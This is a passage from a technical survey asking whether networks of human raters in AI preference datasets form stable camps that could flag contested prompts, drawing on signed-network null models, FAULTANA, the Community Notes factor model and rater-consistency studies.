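| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | 1,500 | 0 | – |
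| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 2,582 | at least 10 | 3,603 | about 0.02 | – |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3–5 | about 1,000 | 0.07–0.24 | – |
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 189 | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| Community Alignment's survey, per country | 60 | about 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.7 | 0.19 |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 123 | 350 | 0.03 |

PRISM records conversations between people in many countries and 21 language models. As Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) explain in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. No two raters share a comparison, so a graph that links raters who agree has no edges. An analyst could instead link raters who prefer the same models, but that graph would only measure their taste in models, so it couldn't identify contested prompts.

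Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons and includes shared prompts so that researchers can study disagreement. A language model generated 1,146 prompts in English, and professionals translated them into the other languages. The figure of 0.02 shared sets per pair of raters assumes that each prompt has ten raters drawn evenly from all five countries, but raters mostly overlap with others who use the same language. If the 2,582 sets of prompts and responses are spread evenly over five languages, two raters in a pool of 600 would share about 0.13 sets on average.

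Extra raters on some prompts would raise that figure, but not by much. The median rater completed 26 conversations. Even if all 26 had started from the 1,146 shared prompts, two such raters would share about 0.6 prompts on average. The dataset can show that a prompt divides its ten raters, but it contains little evidence on whether the same raters also disagree with each other on other prompts.

The survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before collecting the dataset is better suited to a graph. They surveyed 3,000 people per country, which gives about 4.5 million pairs of raters in each. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60, so two people in the same country share an average of 20 × 20/60, or 6.7, prompts. But 60 prompts are too few to search for contested ones, and the researchers had chosen the responses to differ in values.

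Although MultiPref looks usable, with an average of 3.4 shared comparisons per pair of raters, many of those comparisons carry little information. When all four raters choose the same response, their agreement doesn't show which raters tend to side with each other. Raters disagreed on about 39% of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues' definition, which excludes ties and cases where every preference was slight, so an average pair shares only about 1.3 comparisons with such a disagreement. The same definition gives 24% for HelpSteer2, where most pairs of raters share no comparisons.

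DICES-350 has by far the most overlap between raters. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, though the paper flags 19 of the raters as unreliable. *Are we chasing ghosts?* lists 70 to 76 raters per conversation for DICES-350 and 123 for the larger DICES-990, but it seems to have swapped the two datasets. It lists 43,050 entries for DICES-990, which is 350 × 123 and matches the original paper's count for DICES-350.

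The raters in DICES-350 judged whether responses were safe rather than choosing between them, so the dataset couldn't show whether a graph finds contested prompts in reward-model data. It would still be useful for testing the method itself, because almost none of the uncertainty would come from missing votes. However, most of its conversations produced little polarization, as *Are we chasing ghosts?* also reports. That study found that 20 raters per comment are enough to attribute polarization to groups such as men and women. Finding unknown groups is harder, because the analyst must also work out who belongs to them.

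### Shuffling votes instead of edges

A graph of raters, like a retweet graph, needs a baseline for how divided it would look by chance. Salloum and colleagues shuffled edges to get one, but in a graph of raters this breaks up the cliques that each comparison adds. The shuffled graphs therefore look less divided than a graph built from random votes would.

The 100 coin-tossers show how large the error can be. Their two cliques have an E-I index of 1. If the edges are shuffled so that each rater still has 49, the best cut gives a baseline index of at most about 0.2. Subtracting that baseline leaves at least about 0.8, which looks like strong evidence of camps. If the 50 votes for A and 50 votes for B are shuffled among the raters instead, the result is always two cliques of 50, so the baseline is 1 and the corrected score is 0, as it should be. Pooling comparisons makes the error smaller but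 doesn't remove it when many raters judge each comparison.

A suitable null model for votes works as follows:

1. For each comparison, keep the list of raters who judged it and the number of votes for each response.
2. Deal those votes out again at random among the same raters, separately for each comparison.
3. Build the graph from the shuffled votes, cut it in two again and compute the score.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

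This preserves the vote splits, the cliques they create and the pattern of who judged what, so it also accounts for the separation of raters by team or language. It removes only any tendency of particular raters to side with each other across comparisons, which is the evidence for camps.

Suppose four raters judge several comparisons and split 2-2 on each. Four people can be divided into two pairs in three ways. With one comparison, every shuffle gives the same score, so the test correctly gives no evidence. With five comparisons, the probability that the same pairs form every time by chance is (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%. If 100 raters split 50-50, even two comparisons would almost never have identical sides by chance.

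The null model also shows how to weigh agreement. Suppose n_A of the r raters on a comparison chose A and n_B chose B. After a shuffle, two of them agree with probability

expected agreement = (n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1)) / (r(r − 1))

With four raters, the expected agreement between two of them is 1 for a unanimous vote, 1/2 for a 3-1 vote and 1/3 for a 2-2 vote. This is subtracted from their observed agreement, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. A unanimous comparison therefore adds nothing to an edge, while agreement on a 2-2 vote adds 2/3. Without this adjustment, two raters who happened to judge the same easy comparisons would seem to have unusually similar preferences.

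Network researchers have long debated where to apply the null model. *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) distinguishes shuffling the original two-sided graph, which is what shuffling votes does, from shuffling the graph obtained by joining the vertices on one side. Results also depend on what the null model preserves. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) compares four models and traces their different results to the number of connections a pair would be expected to share by chance under each model.

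*Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks* (2025) tests every edge. Two people get a positive edge if they agree significantly more often than a null model predicts, and a negative edge if they disagree significantly more often. MultiPref has too little overlap between raters for this. Two raters choosing at random would agree on all of three shared comparisons 12.5% of the time, so even perfect agreement on three wouldn't pass a 5% test. After the usual strict correction for testing 17,766 pairs, even two raters who always agreed would need 19 shared comparisons to pass. A test of the whole graph combines weak evidence from many pairs, so it has a better chance of finding camps.

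Rejecting the null model doesn't prove that there are two camps. For example, on questions with a right answer, half of the raters might be careful and get it right 90% of the time, while the other half choose at random. Two careful raters then agree 82% of the time, and every other pair agrees 50% of the time. With enough data, the test will detect that votes are related across comparisons. But the careless raters agree with each other no more often than chance predicts, so they aren't a camp. Before treating the two sides as camps, an analyst should check that raters agree more often than the null model predicts within each side, and less often than it predicts between sides.

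A stricter null model could also preserve how often each rater votes with the majority. To build it, one would repeatedly find two raters who judged the same two comparisons, where the first sided with the majority only on one and the second only on the other, and exchange their votes on both comparisons. These swaps change neither the vote splits nor how often each rater sides with the majority. This would remove much of the effect of carelessness, but it could also hide a real minority. If one camp contains 80% of the raters, the other 20% will be outvoted whenever the camps disagree, and a null model that preserves how often they dissent will reproduce much of that division as if it were personal habit.

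## How can many prompts together show which single prompt divides the camps?

A controversy score describes a whole graph. If a graph built from 10,000 comparisons splits cleanly into two camps, the same score applies to comparisons about abortion and comparisons about spreadsheet formulas. To find the contested prompts, an analyst also has to check how closely the votes on each prompt follow the split found from the other prompts.

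Two methods developed for online debates do something like this. FAULTANA sorts people into camps and then scores how strongly each topic divides them. The model behind Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), gives each person and each item a position on a scale without having to sort people into camps.

### Frustrated edges

In a signed graph, every edge is either positive or negative. *Why it is important to consider negative ties when studying polarized debates* uses a Dutch dispute over the Black Pete tradition to argue that a network with only positive ties can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

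A signed graph is balanced if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every positive edge lies within a group and every negative edge runs between the groups. Equivalently, every closed loop in the graph has an even number of negative edges. Suppose Ann agrees with Ben, and Ben agrees with Cal, but Ann and Cal disagree. This loop has one negative edge, so no division fits. Putting all three together leaves a disagreement inside the group, and moving Cal to the other group separates Cal from Ben even though they agree.

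Network researchers call an edge that breaks the pattern frustrated. For a partition P, the frustration is

L(P) = negative edges inside the groups + positive edges between them

The best partition is the one with the lowest frustration, L*. No known method finds it quickly for every large graph, so researchers usually run an approximate search many times and keep the best result.

### Scoring a topic against the camps

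FAULTANA, short for FAULT-line Alignment Network Analysis, comes from *Unpacking polarization*, by Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues. They first turn the ratings that users give each other's posts into positive and negative edges, and find the partition with the fewest frustrated edges. They then fix the camps and look at the ratings on one topic at a time, using two measures:

antagonism = negative ratings on the topic / all ratings on the topic

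camp alignment = 1 − L / L_shuffled

Here L is the number of frustrated ratings on the topic, and L_shuffled is the average number after the researchers randomly shuffle the signs among the same ratings. Camp alignment is 1 if every negative rating is between camps and every positive one is within a camp, and about 0 if the signs are unrelated to the camps.

Because the camps stay fixed during the shuffling, the average is easy to calculate. If a topic has m ratings, a share w of them within camps and a share q of them negative, then

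L_shuffled = m × [w q + (1 − w)(1 − q)]

Suppose a topic has 100 ratings, 40 of them negative, with 50 ratings within camps and 50 between them. Shuffling gives 50 frustrated ratings on average. If 35 of the negative ratings are between camps and 5 are within them, there are 20 frustrated ratings, the 5 negative ones within camps and the 15 positive ones between them, so camp alignment is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If the negative ratings are split evenly, 20 within camps and 20 between them, there are 50 frustrated ratings and camp alignment is 0. Antagonism is 0.4 in both cases, so a measure of how heated the topic is would not distinguish them.

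### What Birdwatch and an Austrian newspaper showed

Fraxanet and colleagues tested the method on about 32,000 ratings among 2,676 users of Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, from the first half of 2021. They also tested it on about 76 million ratings from the comment forums of the Austrian newspaper DerStandard, made by roughly 14,800 users who had rated something in every year from 2014 to 2021.

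Splitting users into two camps gave lower frustration on both sites than any larger number the researchers tried. On Birdwatch, the larger camp had about twice as many users as the smaller one. It mostly attached critical notes to tweets by Republican-leaning authors, while the smaller camp tended to defend such tweets. The method used only the ratings to find the camps, so this pattern is good evidence that they were political.

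However, the published account of how the Birdwatch edges were made conflicts with the number of ratings. It requires the estimated chance of agreement between two users to have a variance below 0.0001. Starting from the uniform assumption that the researchers used for Birdwatch, two users would need 97 ratings, all in agreement, to meet that requirement. But the network has about 25,562 edges from about 32,000 ratings, so at least three-quarters of the edges must each rest on a single rating. The camps can still be right, because a partition pools thousands of weak ties, but an individual edge is weak evidence about the two users it connects.

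DerStandard labels its articles by topic, so the researchers could compare topics. The correlation between antagonism and camp alignment was almost exactly zero. National elections scored high on both measures, and films scored low on both. Conflict over corruption allegations followed camp lines, but there was relatively little of it, perhaps because the accused parties had few defenders among the newspaper's readers.

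Debates about COVID-19 politics and refugees were heated, but they split less along camp lines than debates about elections, abortion or climate change. The researchers point to alliances that cut across left and right, such as the one between anti-vaccine Greens and the anti-state right. A graph-based search for contested prompts could miss this kind of topic. High antagonism would not be enough to identify it, because antagonism is also high when everyone dislikes the same posts.

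The method makes the strong assumption that each user stays in one camp for all eight years. The researchers note that the pandemic could have changed who belonged to which camp. Camp alignment also changed with events. On political topics, it rose after a court overturned the result of Austria's 2016 presidential election and fell back after the vote was repeated.

### Shuffling the signs

The same formula can score a whole network if L* replaces L. Fraxanet and colleagues report a score of 0.40 for DerStandard, but they keep the camps fixed when they shuffle the signs, which biases the comparison in favor of the real network.

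As with retweet graphs, this advantage is largest when the network is sparse. If the network has no closed loops, every arrangement of signs is balanced, so L* is 0 and the score is 1 even when the signs are random. For denser networks, the formula by Dembo and colleagues for the best cut of a random graph also gives a rough estimate of the frustration left when signs are random. The average Birdwatch user has about 19 edges, and at that density random signs would score about 0.35.

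Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, fix this by searching for the best partition again after every shuffle. They studied what happened when Twitter, at the end of February 2022, stopped choosing notes by majority rule and began to favour notes that people with different views agreed were helpful. They built one network from the eight months before the change (1,464 people and 4,881 edges) and one from the seven months after it (1,846 people and 6,933 edges). Their rule for drawing an edge in effect required at least two ratings that agreed. They shuffled the signs in each network 100 times, leaving the edges in place.

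After the new rule, camp alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Among people who had also been active before the rule, camp alignment fell further, to 0.620. People had become more negative about each other's notes, but less along camp lines. The reported 95% interval for the 0.740 figure, 0.739 to 0.741, is far too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty from using 100 shuffles, not the uncertainty in the ratings. Birdwatch was growing at the same time, so the study can't show that the new rule caused these shifts. The study also doesn't compare topics.

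Researchers still disagree about what a shuffle should preserve. *Balance in signed networks* (2018) argues for leaving the edges in place, because moving them too makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the signs or the edges. *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance* (2023) objects that shuffling only the signs ignores how friendly or hostile each person is.

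This method can find false camps. If 100 people all rate each other, and 10 are hostile to everyone while the other 90 like each other, the best partition puts the 10 on one side and the 90 on the other. Only the 45 edges among the hostile people are frustrated. Shuffling the signs and searching again for the best partition leaves about 945 frustrated edges, so camp alignment is 0.95. But the 10 hostile people aren't a camp, because they dislike each other too.

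The remedy is a null model that keeps each person's number of positive and negative edges. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (2023) also develops models of this kind. The choice of null model can affect the conclusion. According to the review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), comparison with one such model supports balance in social networks but indicates the opposite in biological ones, while comparison with another indicates balance in every real network tested.

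For a graph of raters, sign-shuffling has the same flaw as edge-shuffling. Both break up the two opposed groups that any split vote creates, so a single comparison gets the maximum score even if every rater voted at random. To test whether raters form camps, an analyst should instead shuffle the votes and repeat the search for camps after each shuffle.

### A divisive item without any camps

Community Notes asks people to rate short notes that add context to posts. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

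predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how lenient the person is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n place the person and the note on the same scale, which the model learns from the ratings. The product of the two factors raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

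Two notes can have the same average rating of 0.5 even if everyone rates one somewhat helpful, while half the people rate the other helpful and half rate it unhelpful. If people's factors are +1 and −1, the first note gets a factor of 0. The second gets a factor of 0.5 or −0.5 if the split follows people's positions, but about 0 if it is unrelated to them. A large factor, positive or negative, therefore marks a divisive item without anyone having to divide people into camps. The sign shows which end of the scale likes the note.

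The program chooses all these numbers together to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (sum of squared f_u and f_n)

The last two terms are penalties that discourage large values. Once the other terms are known, the best factor for a note is

f_n = sum of (f_u × e_u) / (sum of f_u² + 0.03)

where e_u is the part of person u's rating that μ, i_u and i_n leave unexplained, and the sums run over the people who rated the note. Apart from the small penalty, this is the slope of a line through the note's ratings, with people arranged by their factor. A steep slope means that people at one end rated the note very differently from people at the other.

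Community Notes selects for agreement, so in its basic form it shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and the note's factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A search for contested prompts would look for large factors instead. *Request a Note* (2025) already uses the factor to measure how far ratings of a note diverge, after reproducing 99.7% of the platform's decisions with the public code. But the cut-off of 0.5 wouldn't apply to other data, because doubling every rater factor and halving every note factor leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the penalties set the scale.

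### When the factor misleads

A note can get a large factor without dividing anyone. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model tends to attribute support from one side to the factor, as *Needs More Ratings* (2026) explains. Suppose only people with a factor of 1 have rated a note, and all of them rate it 0.6 higher than μ and their own leniency predict. Helpfulness and the factor could explain these ratings equally well, but the total penalty is smallest when i_n is 0.1 and f_n is 0.5. The model then treats the note as divisive although nobody has objected to it. In preference data, raters from both ends of the scale therefore need to judge each prompt.

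The opposite error occurs when people disagree along a line that the model has no factor for. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, giving each person and each note two factors instead of one. The first factor roughly matches the left-right divide, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions.

To check that the second factor is real, they measured how well the model predicted ratings it had not seen. A large share of the variation would not have been enough evidence, because a two-factor model still divided the variation evenly between its factors when they scrambled the ratings. In another test, they predicted people's ratings on COVID-19 and Ukraine using factors learned from eight other topics. The table gives the typical prediction error, on the scale from 0 to 1. The column for all notes comes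 from a smaller, later release of the data.

| Factors per person | All notes | COVID-19 notes | Ukraine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.335 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.289 | – | – |

On COVID-19 and Ukraine, the second factor reduced the error more than the first. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second factor among people, the improvement disappeared. Opinions on unrelated topics therefore help predict who will like a note about vaccines. It is less clear that trust in institutions is the reason, because the second factor learned from the eight topics only weakly matched the original one.

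The model misses much of this disagreement when it has only one factor. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. Among these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-factor model gives notes of the latter kind an average factor of 0.24, well below the overall average of 0.41, so a search for large factors would rank them as less contested than an ordinary note.

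On both Community Notes and DerStandard, a single division doesn't capture the argument over COVID-19. Immigration divided Community Notes raters along the main political line more than any other topic Andreou and Sirivianos examined, but in Austria it was one of the topics where disagreement cut across the camps. How closely a topic follows the camps therefore depends on who is rating, and a list of contested prompts from one pool of raters may not hold for another.

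A partition can also miss gradual differences between people, such as those on the second factor. People with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the first factor, but people are spread continuously along the second, however active they are. FAULTANA would have to cut that spread somewhere and treat people just on either side of the cut as opponents.

Noise is also a problem. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the public code on simulated ratings, so they knew the true value of every note. With honest raters and as few ratings per note as in the real data, the program failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. In a smaller simulation where all 2,000 people rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%, although helpfulness also varied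 less there. These errors combine mistakes about helpfulness with mistakes about the factor, so they don't show how well the factor alone finds divisive notes. Differences in leniency should also matter less for comparisons, since a rater who chooses one response has to reject the other.

A few very active raters can influence the result. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) removed the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters and reran the program. Of the 152,565 notes it had rated helpful, 4,587 lost that status. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided. An analyst of preference data could refit the model without the most active raters and check whether the same prompts still stand out.

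Ratings can also become more divided after a note appears in public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people with views like its author's rated it more favourably and people with opposing views less favourably. Raters of AI responses seldom see a public verdict before they vote, so this should affect preference data less.

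### Applying the camps to prompts

Neither FAULTANA nor the Community Notes model was designed for comparisons between AI responses. The procedures below are untested proposals for adapting them.

In the data that Fraxanet and colleagues used, an edge joins the person who rates a post to the person who wrote it. A language model writes the responses in most preference data, so the edges have to come from how often two raters agree with each other. The analyst would then proceed as follows:

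1. Set aside a tenth of the prompts, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. For each pair of raters, add up their observed agreement minus their expected agreement on the remaining comparisons. A positive total gives a positive edge and a negative total a negative one, with the size of the total as its weight.
3. Find the partition with the least total weight on frustrated edges. Several partitions may be nearly as good, so repeat the search and leave out raters who keep changing sides.
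4. Deal out the votes again several hundred times and repeat steps 2 and 3, to check that the camps are clearer than chance would produce.
5. Calculate the camp alignment of each comparison that was set aside.
6. Repeat with another tenth until every prompt has a score.

Setting prompts aside avoids double dipping, and raters need as much overlap here as in any other graph of raters.

For step 5, take the raters who judged the comparison and treat each pair of them as an edge, positive if they chose the same response. Let W be the number of pairs in the same camp, B the number in different camps, and q the share of all pairs who disagree. With L as the number of frustrated pairs,

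camp alignment = 1 − L / (W q + B (1 − q))

Antagonism is q. For a single comparison it depends only on the vote split, so only camp alignment adds new information. Shuffling the signs happens to give the same average here as dealing out the votes again, but the spread is different, so an analyst who wants to know how often chance produces a high score should still deal out the votes.

The table shows four comparisons between responses A and B, each judged by ten raters from each camp. The last column gives the size of the factor that a Community Notes model would assign to each comparison if raters had a factor of +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. This calculation ignores the model's penalties and any differences between individual raters.

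| Camp 1 votes for A | Camp 2 votes for A | Antagonism | Camp alignment | Size of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two comparisons have the same 10-10 vote, but only one divides the camps. In the third, A wins 14 to 6, and all six votes against A come from one camp. With equal camps like these, the factor is half the gap between the camps' shares for A, and camp alignment is roughly the square of that gap. The two methods would therefore rank such comparisons in much the same order. They differ more when raters lie along a continuous scale or disagree on several separate dimensions.

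### Applying the factors to prompts

The Community Notes model fits comparisons easily, because it can extend the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models already use. For rater u and comparison c, with σ as the same S-shaped function as before,

P(u prefers the first response) = σ(h_u + d_c + f_u × f_c)

Here d_c plays the part of the reward gap, which is the same for everyone, and h_u is a rater's habit of choosing whichever response comes first. An ordinary reward model has nothing that corresponds to f_u × f_c. The steps would be:

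1. Randomize which response counts as first, then fit the model to most of the prompts to learn each rater's h_u and f_u.
2. Keep those values fixed, and estimate d_c and f_c for each comparison that was left out, using some of its votes.
3. Predict the rest of its votes. Add a second factor if it improves these predictions across the dataset, and stop adding factors when they no longer help.
4. For each comparison, calculate how widely f_u × f_c varies across the whole pool of raters, adding the products if there are several factors. Rank the comparisons by this spread.

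Ranking by the spread works even though the factors have no natural scale. It also finds comparisons that divide raters along a second or third line, which a single partition would miss. If a prompt appears in several comparisons, the analyst should keep the scores separate, since one pair of responses may reveal a disagreement that another does not.

Either method is likely to be unreliable when a prompt has only four votes. If two raters from each camp all vote at random, the vote splits perfectly along the camp line one time in eight. In a dataset of 10,000 such comparisons, about 1,250 would get the highest possible score by chance. This problem didn't arise with DerStandard's topics because each one pooled the ratings on many articles. A developer could likewise pool the comparisons on a topic such as assisted dying and calculate one score for the group, then collect more votes on individual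 prompts in the groups that score highly.

Some prompts will have an evenly split vote but no clear relation to any camp or factor. The analyst would still have to ask the same raters about those prompts again to tell whether they firmly disagree or chose at random.

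## Do raters who disagree belong to stable camps?

A graph can find contested prompts only if raters who disagree on one prompt tend to disagree on others. They won't if their answers change from day to day or their opinions on different prompts are unrelated. Raters may also differ only by degree, with most near the middle and no gap separating them into camps.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 as divergent. Only some of these were strong clashes, where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it. Strong clashes made up 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

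To find out why raters diverged, the researchers read 100 divergent comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more comparisons from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows how common each cause was. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a comparison can have several causes. The last column, which isn't from their study, suggests a lasting preference that could repeatedly put the same raters on the same side.

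| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Possible lasting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | None obvious |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Short or long answers |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Lists or paragraphs |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Perhaps a style of writing |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Simple or expert explanations |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Caution or permissiveness |
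| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | None obvious |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Caution or permissiveness |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Blunt or gentle refusals |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | None, though some raters check more carefully |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement and the most likely to divide raters into stable camps, but a rater's preference for short responses may depend on the question. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. A rater who prefers the short one might still want a long answer about a medical diagnosis.

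Ambiguous prompts are less likely to produce camps. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described how robust such a server is, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Knowing which response a rater preferred is little help in predicting how that rater would read the next ambiguous prompt.

Raters' attitudes to refusals could well be stable, and they are closer to what a developer looking for contested prompts wants to find. But refusals over safety account for 16% of the divergent comparisons in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, so the camps in a rater graph would depend on which prompts the developer collected.

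Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They inferred the causes by reading the prompts and responses. This can show that raters had something to disagree about, but not that they held lasting views on it. Four people choosing at random between a long response and a short one will usually split, and length will look like the reason. Testing whether length divides raters into camps would require checking whether the people who chose the shorter response here also chose shorter responses to other prompts.

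### Do raters stand by their choices?

The most direct test of stability is to ask the same raters again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Slight preferences were less stable, so the study tested its models only on strong ones.

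A rate of 68% could mean that raters are fairly reliable, since people who pick the response they favour 80% of the time would produce it. Camps of such people would be easy enough to detect if most prompts divided them. But the same rate would result if people had completely firm views on 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest, and then most comparisons would add only noise to a rater graph. The margin of error with 75 comparisons is about 11 percentage points either way, and probably larger because only ten people took part.

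How people read before they choose also points to indecision as a source of disagreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, while those who reread the text were more likely to agree. If most disagreement came from people with settled, opposing views, one might expect them to choose quickly. But a person can hesitate between two responses and still have a real but slight preference.

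Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in existing data. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting from the model, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When a participant rated two identical or very similar exchanges, 20% of the scores differed by at least 15 points according to the main text, but an appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how common such inconsistencies are in PRISM.

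They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of its prompts to be rewordings of each other. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

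The same study's best-known result concerns what happens when the less consistent raters are removed. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected among the same number of their ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt and report that filtering out raters with high ratios flipped the verdict between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

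The 18.6% figure should be treated with caution. According to an appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is not 18.6% of any whole number of prompts, so the figure must count something else. The flips with the less consistent half also show that changing who votes can alter verdicts even when it doesn't improve consistency. The ratio doesn't measure only inconsistency, either, because a person who carefully separates mild from severe requests about self-harm will get a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

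For a rater graph, the 13-point gap matters more than the flips. A graph built from these ratings could separate strict raters from lenient ones, but the lenient group would include many people whose ratings follow the themes only loosely, so an analyst could mistake the two groups for camps with opposing values. The ratios also form a continuous range, with no gap between reliable and unreliable people, and neither demographics nor political views predicted them well. Because the ratios varied more across themes than across people, an analyst might do better to look for topics on which most people's judgments are unstable than to discard "bad" raters.

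### Does one disagreement predict another?

Even if each rater's choices are perfectly stable, raters form camps only if those choices are related across prompts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two responses can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If this held in every setting, no rater graph built from pairwise choices could reveal camps.

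The result presumably concerns data in which nobody can link several choices to the same person. If choices can be linked, camps can be identified from pairwise choices when enough people judge at least three of the same comparisons. Suppose there are two camps, and each person's votes are independent of one another once their camp is known. With three comparisons there are seven unknowns: the size of the first camp and each camp's probability of choosing the first response in each comparison. Three votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers, which is generally enough to solve for the unknowns. With two comparisons there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers, which is too few.

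Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used a method that doesn't require raters to share comparisons at all. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content and style. Let Δ be the difference between the embeddings of two responses. The method predicts

P(rater u prefers the first response) = σ(Δ · (v + v_u))

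The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The list v gives the features raters in general reward, and v_u gives rater u's departures from it. If one camp likes formal answers and another dislikes them, their members' v_u will point in opposite directions. This product resembles the product of factors in the Community Notes model, except that each response's position comes from its text instead of other people's votes.

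The researchers applied the method to 1,029 raters in PRISM and 200 English-language raters in Community Alignment. The Community Alignment model correctly predicted about 67% of comparisons held out from training. Removing every rater's personal term, v_u, changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal terms didn't improve predictions for PRISM either. In Community Alignment, they still didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty on large departures or looked only at the raters who had supplied the most data. Fitting a v_u for each new rater from five pairs of responses made predictions about one percentage point less accurate. With more pairs, predictions were about as accurate as they were without v_u.

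This is the strongest evidence against camps in real preference data. If raters held opposing tastes that applied across prompts, a person's earlier choices should have helped to predict their later ones. The result also casts doubt on the idea, which the taxonomy might suggest, that some raters consistently prefer longer responses and others shorter ones. In Community Alignment, the response with more words won only 50.8% of the time, which could mean either that nobody cares about length or that two equal camps cancel out. If those camps existed, the personal terms should have revealed them, provided that the embeddings record length.

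To show that the method can find camps where they exist, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters with conflicting tastes. Predictions based on each rater's own direction were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. They also planted two opposing camps in the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

However, the planted camps were much easier to find than real ones would be. The researchers made every pair of responses differ on the disputed feature by half the typical distance between two embeddings. If embeddings were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the difference along any one direction would usually be about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted signal was roughly 32 times as strong. Real embeddings aren't spread so evenly, but the test still gives little evidence about whether the method would detect a mild but lasting disagreement.

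The embeddings could also be a problem because they came from a reward model trained to predict preferences with a single score, and that training may have weakened features on which people differ. The method also gives each rater one direction for all prompts, so it would miss someone who wants caution on medical questions and boldness in fiction. A rater graph restricted to one topic might still find a division that this method can't represent.

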